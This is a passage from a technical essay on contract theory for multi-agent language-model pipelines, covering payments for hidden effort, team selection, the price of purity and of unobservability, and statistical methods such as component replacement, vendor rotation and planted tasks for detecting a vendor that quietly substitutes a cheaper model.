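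How important each agent appears also depends on how the tester simulates low effort. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared removing an agent with swapping its model for another. In systems with an orchestrator, tested on a Minecraft planning benchmark, removal put most of the importance on a few roles, while swapping models spread it much more evenly. Swapping is the better test for setting pay, because an agent that holds back still produces something. The substitute should be the model that the agent would fall back on in practice.

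Lu and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, in which a language model predicts how the system would have done without certain agents. On the same benchmark, its predictions disagreed with reruns in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the system failed. A payer who relied on these predictions would tend to underestimate marginal contributions and overpay.

### How backups, votes and retries hide effort

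Now suppose the three agents back one another up by all attempting the same task, with the same δ, γ and cost. If everyone works, the system fails with probability 0.05³, so it succeeds with probability 0.999875. If one agent holds back, the probability of success falls to 0.9995. Each agent's marginal contribution is therefore 0.000375, and the expected payment to each rises to about 2,666.

Careful work by one agent changes the result only when both of the others fail, which happens once in 400 jobs. Even then, careful work raises the chance of success by only 15 percentage points. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that, in general, an agent whose work matters less needs higher pay, or it will free ride on the others.

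Few payers would want to buy that effort, because three agents that all hold back already succeed 99.2% of the time. Getting one of them to work takes an expected payment of 166 times the cost of the effort and raises the success rate by 0.6 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a good result is worth more than about 27,700 times the cost of the effort. Even showing that one agent's effort matters when the other two work would take roughly 17,000 full runs at each effort level.

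Voting has a milder version of the same effect. If the final answer is decided by majority vote among three agents, one agent's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens in 9.5% of jobs with the example's numbers. Each agent's marginal contribution is 0.014, and its expected pay is about 70, eleven times what it is in the strict chain.

A retry does this within a single component. Suppose the search agent in the original chain notices every failed attempt and tries once more. Its success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.9975 with effort and from 0.80 to 0.96 without. Effort now adds less than 4 percentage points instead of 15, so the expected pay for it rises from 6.33 to 26.6, even if the effort still costs 1 in total.

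*NetAgent* (2026) describes a real system that analyses network traffic, with one agent that plans, one that writes and runs code, and one that decides. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a small 9-billion-parameter model in the code-writing agent lowered the system's score for detecting web attacks by only 0.06 points out of 100, because the system's recovery routines corrected the extra errors. The small model also wrote 4.9 times as much code. A payer who looked only at the detections would have seen almost no sign of the model change or the extra code.

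Safeguards can also mask each other's effects. Favreau and colleagues removed six features from their phone system one at a time, including a loop detector and a final check of the goal. No single removal made a statistically significant difference, but all six together added 11.7 points. If a separate vendor supplied each feature, the formula would require enormous payments to each vendor.

These calculations for backups and votes assume that components fail independently, but language models often don't. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that majority voting among model-written programs captured less than half of the gain that independent failures would give. All twelve models tested gained more from partners of a different kind than from copies of themselves. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one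 model fail together far more often than independence predicts. For a payer with a redundant system, downgrading one component and rerunning the whole system is therefore safer than multiplying failure rates, although it is expensive.

### Which components to pay

The payer does not have to pay every component to exert effort. Babaioff and colleagues work through the smallest interesting cases, which have two components with an effort cost of 1, δ = 3/4 and γ = 1/4.

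| | Strict chain | Redundant system |
|---|---|---|
| Success if neither, one or both work | 1/16, 3/16, 9/16 | 7/16, 13/16, 15/16 |
| Promise if only one works | 8 | 2.67 |
| Promise to each if both work | 2.67 | 8 |
| Best choice when effort is hidden | Both, if the project is worth more than 6; otherwise neither | One from 5.78, both from 102.67 |
| Best choice when effort is visible | Both, if the project is worth more than 4; otherwise neither | One from 2.67, both from 8 |

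In the strict chain, the payer never hires just one component. The same pattern holds for chains of any length with identical components, and the pay formula shows why. In the three-agent example, each working agent costs 6.33 in expectation, however many of the others work. The first agent's effort raises success by 9.6 points, the second's by 11.4 and the third's by 13.5. If the first is worth its price, the others are better value still. The payer should therefore buy effort from all three when a good report is worth more than 55, and from none of them below that. If effort were visible, the switch would come at 8.7. (The cost of this delay belongs to the *price of unobservability*, which the next section takes up.)

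In a redundant system, by contrast, the payer adds components one at a time as the project becomes more valuable. Hiring the second component in the table is very expensive because it makes the first one less necessary. The first component's marginal contribution falls from 3/8 to 1/8, so the payer must also triple the payment promised to it.

This side effect can lead the payer to pass over the better component. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with three components, again with an effort cost of 1, and a project worth 200. The project succeeds 95% of the time when only component 1 works, but only 1% of the time when component 2 or component 3 works alone. If 2 and 3 both work, it succeeds 99% of the time, and if 1 and 3 both work, 99.01%. Component 1 is thus more productive than component 2 in any combination.

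If effort were visible, the payer would choose components 1 and 3. When effort is hidden, component 3 has little incentive to work, because component 1 is so strong that component 3's work adds only 4 points. The payer would have to promise component 3 about 25. Components 2 and 3 depend on each other completely, so promising each of them 1.02 is enough. The payer earns about 196 from components 2 and 3, 172 from components 1 and 3, and 189 from component 1 alone.

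Higher productivity alone therefore does not guarantee a component its place, but Babaioff and colleagues prove that it does if the component also makes the other components' effort matter more. For someone assembling a pipeline, this might mean that a highly capable generalist can be a poor match for agents whose effort is hard to see.

### Finding the best team

For a strict chain whose components have equal costs, Babaioff and colleagues show that the payer can find the best team by ranking the components by δ/γ, the factor by which effort multiplies a component's chance of success, and adding them in that order. This leaves only *n* + 1 candidate teams to compare in a chain of *n* components.

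Suppose the agents in the research pipeline differ as follows, with effort still costing 1 for each.

| Agent | δ | γ | δ/γ | Expected pay | Project value at which the payer adds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 2.71 | 10.4 |
| Search | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 6.33 | 47.8 |
| Writing | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 19.6 | 434 |

For a report worth 100, the payer should pay the analysis and search agents for effort and let the writing agent use its cheap model. The writing agent has the highest success rate of the three, but it would succeed nearly as often with the cheap model.

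Without a helpful structure like this, a payer may have to consider every possible team, and the number of teams doubles with each added component, from 8 with three components to more than a million with twenty. A computer can run through a million teams quickly, but it needs each team's probability of success. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) constructs cases in which one team of half the components works very well and all other teams of that size do badly. With twenty components, a payer might have to learn the success probabilities of 184,755 teams to find it.

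The problem can be hard to solve even when the payer knows exactly how the system is wired. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* also proves that it is #P-hard for a broad class of networks, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle. According to *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023), finding the exact best team is NP-hard for a redundant system whose components differ. However, Emek and Feldman found a fast method in 2012 that comes as close to the best as the payer likes.

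Researchers have since looked for algorithms that work for whole families of systems. The most progress concerns *substitutes*, systems in which each component's effort adds less as more of the others work. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, set the value of success to 1 and write the payer's profit from a team S as

g(S) = (1 − sum of cᵢ/Δᵢ over the team) × f(S)

where f(S) is the probability of success when that team works. The formula behaves badly even in simple cases. If each of two components succeeds half the time alone, both together succeed 75% of the time, and effort costs 0.25, then hiring one earns the payer 0.25. Hiring both would mean promising each of them the project's entire value.

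Their algorithm looks for a team S in which each member's marginal contribution Δᵢ is large compared with the square root of its cost cᵢ. If Δᵢ is at least √(2cᵢf(S)) for every member, then cᵢ/Δᵢ ≤ Δᵢ/(2f(S)). Among substitutes, the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the promises cᵢ/Δᵢ add up to at most half the project's value and the payer keeps at least half. To find such a team, the algorithm gives each component a price based on the square root of its cost and picks a team whose success probability is high relative to its total price. It then drops members until the remaining contributions are large enough.

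This was the first fast method to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible profit, whatever the size of the team, but the fraction was tiny, at 1/642.7 for algorithms that can only look up a given team's chance of success. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, raised it to 1/6.128, or about 16%. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues reach 1/2.311, or 43%. Their version is also considerably more realistic for language models, because it allows the project to succeed when nobody makes an effort, which the other two rule out.

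When components are substitutes, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best profit in every case. When components strengthen one another's effort, *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* notes that even guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best profit is NP-hard in general. Strict chains are an exception to this second result.

This hardness matters little for a pipeline of three or four agents that each either work or don't, because the payer can check every possible team. The problem becomes hard again when each agent has many hidden choices instead of one. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) prove that if such choices strengthen one another, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best profit, even for two agents, unless P = NP.

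All of these contracts may pay components very different amounts, which vendors might resist and which takes some administration. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) studies payers who must promise the same sum to everyone they hire. For substitutes, it gives a fast algorithm that secures a fixed fraction of the best equal-pay profit. It also shows that the profit lost by requiring equal pay grows very slowly with the number of agents *n*, at worst in proportion to log n / log log n. If payments may differ by up to a factor of two, the algorithm's guarantee worsens by at most that factor.

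Those bounds do not cover strict chains, where equal pay can be costly even for a small team. In the uneven research pipeline, getting effort from both analysis and search costs the payer an expected 9.0 with separate promises and 12.7 with equal ones, because analysis has to receive as much as search. Adding the writing agent raises the expected costs to 28.6 and 58.8.

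## What the team-contract bounds say and what they leave out

Under the contracts described so far, part of each payment is rent, because effort is hidden. The payer also passes up arrangements in which a component works on only some of its jobs, because each component either always works or never does. Theorists have proved limits on both losses, and the results are easy to mix up. For example, *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* contains bounds on "the principal's gain", which means the gain from letting components randomise their effort while the payer still sees only the final result. The phrase could be mistaken for the gain from watching the components.

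The *price of purity* measures how much the payer can gain when components may randomise rather than only make "pure" choices, the game theory term for choices without randomness. It is the largest ratio, across all project values, of the payer's best profit when components may randomise to its best profit when they may not. A price of 1 means that randomising never increases the payer's best profit.

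The *price of unobservability* measures the loss from hidden effort as the largest ratio, over all project values, of the payer's best profit when effort is visible to its best when effort is hidden. It is never smaller than the price of purity, because a payer who sees effort can do at least as well as one who relies on randomising. In a strict chain, the price of unobservability has no upper limit, even though the price of purity is 1.

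### What randomised effort can gain

A component randomises its effort if, for example, it sends a randomly chosen 92% of its jobs to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one. The partial substitution that *API-TAIL* tries to detect works in much the same way. Surprisingly, a payer can sometimes profit from this randomisation.

In an example from *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, the result is good if either of two components succeeds, and a good result is worth 233. Effort costs a component 1 and raises its chance of success from 0.01% to 90%.

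| | One always works, the other never | Both always work | Each works on a random 92% of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result | 90.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Promise to each component that works | 1.11 | 11.11 | 6.46 |
| Payer's profit | 208.7 | 208.7 | 213.6 |

If both components always make an effort, each one's effort matters only in the 10% of jobs where the other fails, so effort is expensive to buy. If each uses its cheap model on 8% of jobs, the other's effort matters more often. The promised payments then fall by 42%, while the chance of a good result falls by only 2 percentage points, leaving the payer 2.3% better off.

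None of this would work if effort were visible. The payer would then pay each component exactly what its effort cost, and the profit from a random mixture would be an average of the profits from the options it mixes, so it couldn't exceed the highest of them.

Randomising doesn't help in a strict chain either. If some components work only part of the time under a contract, the payer does better with one under which they always work. The project then succeeds more often, and the payer can promise less for each success, because each component's effort matters more when the others are more likely to succeed. In the three-agent research pipeline, if every agent worked on 90% of its jobs, the payer would have to promise each of them 7.63 for a good report and would get one 81.7% of the time. If they always worked, it would promise each of them 7.39 and get a good report 85.7% of the time.

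The same argument covers every system in which each component's effort matters more when the others work. But strict chains are the only way of combining tasks for which it holds whatever the success probabilities are. For any other way, *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* shows how to choose δ and γ so that randomising raises profit by at least 2.3%.

| System | Price of purity |
|---|---|
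| Strict chain of any length | Exactly 1 |
| *n* interchangeable components, or any *n* components with decreasing returns | At most *n* |
| Any two components | At most 2 |
| Two interchangeable components | At most 1.5 |
| Redundant system of identical components, with δ + γ = 1 and δ above one half | At most 1.154 |
| Largest value found in simulations | 1.0233 |

All the bounds except the one for strict chains assume that effort costs every component the same. Economists say a system has "decreasing returns" when its components are substitutes, as in a redundant system. For such systems, the bound of *n* holds because, if *k* components randomise, the payer could instead hire only the most productive of them. That component alone achieves at least 1/*k* of the group's success probability and costs no more than the group did, so the payer keeps at least 1/*k* of the profit.

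For language models, a cruder bound is often more useful. The price of purity cannot exceed the chance of success when every agent works divided by the chance when none does. If the three research agents backed one another up by all attempting the same task, those chances would be 99.99% and 99.2%, so randomising could raise the payer's profit by at most 0.8%.

Even the 2.3% gain in the two-component example would be hard to achieve. A component randomises only if working and holding back pay it the same, so a slightly different promise breaks the arrangement. The payer would need to know δ and γ exactly, but test runs give only estimates. The promise of 6.46 also supports another equilibrium, in which one component always works and the other never does. The payer's profit would then be about 198, so it would risk losing 10.6 to gain 4.9. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* adds that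 when components keep switching to their best reply to one another, they settle on fixed choices, not random ones.

### Whether one constant limits the gain in every system

The general bound grows with the number of components, but no simulation showed a gain above 2.3%. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* therefore conjectured that a single constant limits the price of purity for all systems with any number of components.

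*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) proves this for systems with decreasing returns. The theorem also allows components to have different costs, choose among many actions and coordinate their random choices. It covers every *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint random plan in which no component would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. This matters for software agents that learn by trial and error, because learning typically leads to such plans and may never reach a Nash equilibrium.

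The proof starts with any such plan and builds a contract without randomness that keeps a fixed fraction of the profit:

1. If one component receives more than three-quarters of the project's value and produces nearly all of the result, hire only that component and raise its share.
2. If one component receives that much but the others still contribute enough, drop it and double the shares of the others.
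3. If no component receives that much, divide the components into two groups so that neither group receives more than three-quarters of the value. Keep the more productive group and raise its members' shares by a sixth.

In the last two cases, higher shares guarantee an equilibrium without randomness that still produces a good part of the original result. Splitting the group gives the weakest guarantee, that the payer keeps at least 1/112 of the original profit. The proof therefore establishes a constant bound of 112, far above the 1.0233 found in simulations. For a pipeline of ten interchangeable agents, the old bound of *n* is 10, which is much tighter.

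The answer changes if decreasing returns are replaced by subadditivity, a weaker condition requiring only that two groups working together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Dütting and colleagues construct a subadditive example in which the gain from randomising grows in proportion to √n. Ezra and colleagues have since proved that the gain can't grow any faster in subadditive systems, even if the components coordinate. The example matters little in practice for today's pipelines, because randomising helps only when the example has more than 700 components.

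If efforts can combine in any way, four components are enough to make the gain from randomness unbounded. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, two components each have an effort cost of 1, and two helpers can work for free. Every arrangement without randomness leaves the payer with nothing. For instance, if both costly components and one helper work, the result is worth 2.618, but the costly components together need all of it (38.2% and 61.8%). If each helper instead works on a random 19.1% of jobs, the costly components need 49.4% each and the payer keeps the remaining 1.1%.

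That 1.1% comes to about 0.025 on a result worth 2.21 on average. The ratio is infinite only because the profit without randomness is zero.

Both counterexamples rely on components whose effort is free, so they do not quite refute the original conjecture, which assumed that effort costs every component the same. They do not settle the case of equal costs without decreasing returns.

Dütting and colleagues show that in a strict chain where each component either works or doesn't, the payer gains nothing from randomised effort, even when the components coordinate it. A payer with a strict chain can therefore ignore randomised effort, and one with a redundant system loses little by ignoring it.

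### What hidden effort costs

Babaioff and colleagues calculate the loss from hidden effort for their two-component examples with δ = 3/4 and γ = 1/4. In the strict chain, the loss is worst when the project is worth 6. The payer then earns 1.375 if effort is visible and 0.375 if it is hidden, a ratio of 3.67. In the redundant system, the worst ratio is 1.46, for a project worth 5.78.

The price of unobservability is provably at most 2*n* for any system of *n* components with decreasing returns and equal costs. This bound is within a factor of four of the best possible, because there is a system whose price is at least *n*/2. Its components contribute almost independently, each adding nearly the same amount to the chance of success.

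For example, suppose a project succeeds 4% of the time when none of its ten components works, and each component that works adds just under 4 points. Effort costs 1 per component, and a good result is worth 50. If effort is visible, the payer buys it from all ten, the project succeeds 44% of the time, and the payer earns about 12. If effort is hidden, the payer must promise each component it wants to work about 25 if the project succeeds. Two such promises use up the whole 50, so the payer does best by buying no effort and earning 2. The ratio of the payer's earnings with visible effort to those with hidden effort is about 6.

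Hidden effort reduces the payer's profit much less in a redundant pipeline of language models. The earlier crude bound applies here too, because a payer who sees effort can earn at most the full value of the best success rate, and one who doesn't can always collect what the system produces without effort. For the three research agents acting as backups, hidden effort therefore costs the payer at most 0.8% of its profit.

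When each component's effort matters more as the others work, the price of unobservability has no upper limit. Babaioff and colleagues prove this with strict chains of identical components, for which they find an exact formula. In such a chain, the payer buys effort either from everyone or from no one, and the formula follows in four steps:

1. With hidden effort, buying it from all *n* components costs an expected ncδ/(δ − γ), as the payment formula shows. The project then succeeds with probability δⁿ instead of γⁿ.
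2. The payer switches from buying no effort to buying all of it at the project value v\* where both choices earn the same: γⁿv\* = δⁿv\* − ncδ/(δ − γ).
3. The ratio of profits is largest at this value. Just below it, a payer who sees effort is already buying it and earning more with every increase in the project's value, while one who doesn't is still going without. Above it, both buy effort and the difference between their profits stays fixed as the profits themselves grow.
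4. At v\*, the payer earns δⁿv\* − nc if effort is visible and γⁿv\* if it is hidden. Dividing one by the other and substituting for v\* gives

price of unobservability = (δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ

The formula grows without limit as the chain gets longer, or as γ approaches zero while δ stays fixed. For the research pipeline, it gives (0.95/0.80)² + 1 − 0.80/0.95 = 1.57.

### How a small loss can produce a huge ratio

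An unbounded ratio sounds like an unlimited loss, but the loss can be tiny. At v\*, the difference between the two profits is exactly the rent that the payer would give up by buying effort from everyone. The formula can therefore also be written as

price of unobservability = 1 + (total rent)/(profit without effort at v\*)

The ratio can be large because the rent is large or because the profit in the denominator is close to zero. The table compares these cases for strict chains with δ = 0.95 and an effort cost of 1.

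| Components | γ | Project value v\* | Profit if effort is visible | Profit if effort is hidden | Loss | Ratio | Ratio at twice v\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 10,638 | 9,118 | 8,836 | 282 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 55.0 | 44.2 | 28.2 | 16.0 | 1.57 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.357 | 0.0039 | 0.353 | 91 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 129 | 67.2 | 13.8 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 365 | 110.9 | 4.2 | 106.7 | 26 | 1.79 |

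For the three-component chains, the ratio falls and the loss grows as γ rises. With γ = 0.10, a component that holds back nearly always fails, so a good result is strong evidence of effort and the rent is 0.12 per component. The ratio is 91 because a chain in which nobody works succeeds once in a thousand jobs and earns the payer almost nothing. With γ = 0.80, the rent is 5.33 per component and the ratio is 1.57. With γ = 0.94, the rent is 94 per component and the ratio is barely above 1.

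The extreme ratios also occur only in a narrow range of project values. In the chain with a ratio of 91, doubling the project's value from 3.9 to 7.8 lowers the ratio to 1.11. A payer would see something close to the worst case only on a project that was hardly worth doing.

Long chains are more worrying because the loss grows along with the ratio. Each extra component with γ = 0.80 adds 5.33 to the total rent. The chance of success without effort falls from 51% with three components to 11% with ten and 1.2% with twenty, so the payer gets less and less if it forgoes effort. Even at twice v\*, a payer with a 20-component chain would earn 79% more if it could see effort.

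The kind of loss depends on the project's value. When a good report from the three-agent pipeline is worth between 8.7 and 55, the loss is value that nobody receives, because useful work doesn't get done. Above 55, all three agents work, and the loss of 16 is money the payer gives them.

Babaioff and colleagues conclude that monitoring is likely to be most worthwhile when components depend on one another, and that a payer whose components are substitutes may do better to pay on the outcome alone. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much to spend on monitoring. In the three-agent pipeline, perfect monitoring of effort could never be worth more than 16 per report, however valuable the report was. With γ = 0.10, that limit falls to 0.353, even though the ratio is 58 times higher.

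### Why monitoring adds nothing in one network model

The earlier paper *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (Feldman, Chuang and colleagues, 2005) seems to contradict all this. It studies a sender whose data packets pass through a chain of independently owned network nodes. Each node can forward a packet, at a cost, or drop it. The sender sees only whether the packet arrives, and packets sometimes get lost even when every node forwards them. Although this is a strict chain, the sender earns exactly as much without monitoring as with it.

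Suppose there are three nodes, forwarding a packet costs 1, and each of the four links loses 5% of packets. The sender promises the nodes 1.17, 1.11 and 1.05, in order along the path, if the packet arrives. All three forward it, and it arrives 81.5% of the time. The first node receives an average of 0.95 per packet sent, which equals its average cost because 5% of packets never reach it. The other two nodes' average payments also equal their average costs, so the sender pays no rent.

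This happens because γ is zero. A node that drops a packet can't succeed by luck, so it can't collect the reward without doing the work. Rent in a strict chain is cγ/(δ − γ) per component, so when γ = 0 there is no rent for monitoring to reduce.

This is also consistent with the ratio growing without limit as γ approaches zero. As γ shrinks, the loss shrinks, but the profit without effort shrinks faster. At γ = 0, a payer who can't see effort starts buying it at the same project value as one who can, and both earn the same profit. Babaioff and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every project has some chance of success without effort.

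The monitoring in the routing model shows whether a packet reached the next node, but not the effort behind that result. With monitoring, the sender can offer every node the same 1.05 for getting the packet to the next one, which makes forwarding each node's best choice whatever the others do. Without it, a node that expects a later one to drop the packet has no reason to forward it. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation more dependable but does not reduce what the sender pays.

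Language models are more like the nodes in a variation in the same paper, where a node chooses between high-quality and low-quality forwarding and a packet can get through either way. Feldman and colleagues prove that monitoring still adds nothing to the sender's profit if the sender can fine the nodes. If it can't, it has to pay them more than their costs.

In the research pipeline, fines would remove the rent. If the client could see only the final report, it could pay each agent 2.05 when the report was good and fine it 5.33 when the report was bad. If the client could judge each agent's step separately, it could pay 1.33 for a success and charge the same fine for a failure. Either way, an agent that works receives 1 on average, which is exactly what its effort costs. The fine equals the rent the agent would otherwise collect. But under the contract on the final report, a vendor that worked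 carefully would still be fined for one report in seven, and many vendors would refuse such terms.

All of these bounds compare one average profit with another, and none of them shows which agent is at fault. Under the contract that promises each research agent 7.39, the theory predicts that all three will work, and one report in seven will still be wrong even though no agent held back effort.

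## What a failed result reveals about which component failed

If the contract works as intended, the client can be certain that all three research agents worked, so the 14.3% of reports that still go wrong must be due to bad luck rather than to an agent holding back effort. The client still withholds payment for these reports, because the agents work only if a bad report costs them money.

Few clients can be that certain. They may have set the promised payments slightly too low, or a vendor may be renting a weaker model than it thinks. A client that allows for these possibilities can learn a little about effort from a failure.

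### One wrong report

Suppose the client believes that each agent holds back with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. After one wrong report, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the search agent held back:

1. An agent that might be holding back completes its task with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 93.5%.
2. The chain therefore succeeds with probability 0.935³ = 81.7% and fails with probability 18.3%.
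3. If the search agent did hold back, the chain fails with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.935² = 30.1%.
4. The chance that it held back, given the failure, is 0.10 × 0.301 / 0.183 = 16.5%.

The same calculation applies to the other two agents, so the probability that each of the three held back rises from 10% to 16.5%. There is still a 57% chance that nobody held back. A good report lowers each agent's probability of having held back to 8.6%.

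Even if the client learned that the search step had gone wrong, the chance that the search agent had withheld effort would be only 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.065, or 31%. Feldman and colleagues point out that in packet networks, a sender who can tell where a packet was lost may not know whether the node dropped it on purpose or whether congestion, interference or data corruption caused the loss.

### When suspicion is uneven

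A failed result casts suspicion unevenly if effort matters more for some agents than for others. The table shows the same calculation for the uneven research pipeline from the section on payments, again starting from 10% suspicion for each agent.

| Agent | δ | γ | δ/γ | Suspicion after a bad report | Suspicion after a good report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 27.3% | 6.6% |
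| Search | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Writing | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 12.3% | 9.5% |

If the client initially suspects every component equally of holding back effort, the order of its suspicions after a failure depends only on δ/γ, not on how often each component fails overall. For example, an agent that succeeds 76% of the time with effort and 64% without has the same δ/γ as the search agent. If a chain containing both fails, this agent is much more likely to have caused the failure, but the client should suspect the two equally of holding back.

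The client's earlier opinion of the vendors also matters. Suppose the three agents are identical again, but the search vendor has a poor reputation, so the client starts with a 30% suspicion of it and a 10% suspicion of each of the others. A wrong report raises these to 43% and 15.5%, but most of the gap between the search vendor and the others was there before the report arrived.

In each of these cases, the client learns from the report only that it is wrong. All the evidence about which agent failed comes from test runs or past dealings, and if those are out of date, the client will suspect the wrong agent.

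### Many reports from the same team

With more reports, the client can become confident that *something* is wrong. If one of the three identical agents always holds back, the success rate falls from 85.7% to 72.2%. By the usual formula, about 50 reports are enough for a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The client might, for example, raise an alarm when at least 12 of 50 reports are wrong. This would happen 4.6% of the time if no agent held back and 77% of the time if one did.

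The alarm shows only that the success rate is lower than expected. Harder questions or an overestimate of δ in the original tests would also set it off.

The client can't learn which agent is responsible from these reports, however many there are. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different patterns of data, so that enough data would reveal it. Write q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the three agents' actual success rates. If the jobs are independent, the probability of any particular sequence with *k* good reports out of *N* is

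(q₁q₂q₃)ᵏ (1 − q₁q₂q₃)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The three rates appear only as a product, so the reports can reveal only that product. A product of 0.722 fits a search agent at 0.80 with the other two at 0.95. It fits equally well if the analysis or writing agent is the one at 0.80, or if all three have fallen to about 0.897.

If the client knows that each agent either always works or always holds back, a long record at 72.2% means that exactly one is holding back. The probability that any particular agent is the one then settles at one in three.

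Differences between agents help a little in identifying which one held back. In the uneven pipeline, the success rate falls from 88.4% to 55.9% if analysis holds back, to 74.5% if search does, and to 83.9% if writing does. A client who knew every value of δ and γ exactly could identify the agent if only one held back and it did so on every job. But an analysis agent that uses its cheap model on 43% of its jobs also lowers the success rate to 74.5%, and the client can't tell it from a search agent that always uses its cheap model by looking at the pass/fail record.

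*Identifying the Deviator* (2022) proves that when players are supposed to follow set strategies and one of them deviates, an outside observer can usually tell which one from the outcomes. In its opening example, though, Alice and Bob are each supposed to toss a fair coin, and the observer sees a separate sequence of heads and tails from each, whereas the client of a pipeline sees only one sequence that all the agents produced together.

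### Replacing one component at a time

To break the tie, the client has to change the team. Suppose it has a trusted substitute for each agent, one it knows makes an effort and succeeds 95% of the time. It can then run three altered teams, each with one original agent replaced.

| Team | If search holds back | If analysis holds back | If writing holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
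| Search replaced | 85.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Analysis replaced | 72.2% | 85.7% | 72.2% |
| Writing replaced | 72.2% | 72.2% | 85.7% |

The original team's success rate is the same in every column, so the client can't tell from its record which agent shirked. An altered team's success rate recovers only if the agent the client replaced is the one that shirked.

If the client is sure that exactly one agent is holding back, it can accuse the one whose replacement gave the highest success rate. With 50 reports from each altered team, it would be right about 92% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it needs about 65 reports from each team, or 195 in all, which is nearly four times as many as it took to notice the problem.

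A client who doesn't know how many agents are shirking should run the original team alongside the altered ones and compare each altered team with it. About 160 reports from each of the four teams, or 640 in all, give an 80% chance of catching a lone shirker while keeping the risk of any false accusation below 5%.

If two agents hold back, replacing one at a time understates how much each agent matters. With search and analysis both at 80%, the original team succeeds 60.8% of the time. Replacing either agent raises this to 72.2%, and replacing both raises it to 85.7%. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles such interactions by swapping the modules of a language-model agent in every combination. It then computes each module's *Shapley value*, its average contribution over all possible orders of the swaps. In this example, search and analysis would each get half of the total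 improvement, or 12.5 percentage points. The drawback is that an agent with four modules requires running 16 versions.

Replacement tests show that a component does worse than its substitute, but not why. If the trusted search agent is more capable, the success rate will rise even if the original was working as hard as it could. To infer low effort, the client must know what the original agent can do when it tries. The test also assumes that the agents don't change their behavior during the test, and that the substitute works as well with the other agents' formats and habits as the original did.

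In a redundant system, backups hide each component's effort, so the client should switch the backups off instead of replacing components. A single agent then succeeds 95% of the time if it puts in effort and 80% if it shirks. Flagging any agent that fails at least four of 27 jobs would catch 82% of shirkers and wrongly flag 4% of agents that put in effort.

### Rotating components and planting tasks

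A client who buys many reports can look for a shirking agent during ordinary jobs by mixing vendors. Suppose each of the three roles has two vendors, giving eight possible teams. If one of the search agents shirks, the four teams that include it succeed 72.2% of the time and the other four 85.7%. The client can use the same reports to compare the two analysis agents and the two writing agents. About 380 reports, many of which the client would have needed anyway, spread evenly over the eight teams, give an 80% chance of finding one shirker among the six agents, again with at most a 5% risk of a false accusation.

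Rotation only compares agents that do the same job. If both search agents hold back, all eight teams succeed 72.2% of the time, the same rate as if both analysis agents held back. Both search agents could easily hold back if their vendors rent their model from the same dishonest reseller.

Planted tasks avoid this problem. The client commissions a report whose answer it already knows and designs the job so that only one agent is likely to cause an error. To test the analysis agent, the client could name the one paper that matters and ask for a single number from a confusing table, so that the search and the writing are trivial. If the other agents never fail on such jobs, the client is again comparing 95% with 80%, and 27 planted jobs per agent are enough.

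The client can do much better by choosing jobs that an agent usually fails when it holds back. If an agent gets only one planted job in ten right when it holds back, but 95% right when it works, three jobs are enough to tell which it is doing. An agent that holds back will fail at least two of them 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for one that works.

*Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) describes a planted task in a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money out first. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

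The trick works because Bob can't tell the nights apart. Likewise, planted jobs must look like any others, or an agent could use its strong model on them and its cheap model on the rest. A client should also vary the planted jobs, since agents can learn shortcuts that work only on familiar material.

How much of this a client can do depends on whether it has access to the connections between the agents. A client who assembles the pipeline can swap one agent for another even if the agents are opaque, as they are under the A2A standard. If a single vendor sells all three agents as one service, the client can't replace or rotate any of them. The client also can't use methods that divide credit using the record of a single run, such as the one in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), unless the vendor provides that record.

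Planted tasks can still work on a sealed service because the client controls the questions. But the client has to guess which step a question will test, and an unseen retry or final check may repair the mistake the question was meant to reveal. If the client can't guess the step, it can learn only the product of the steps' success rates.

### Detecting a deviation and identifying the deviator

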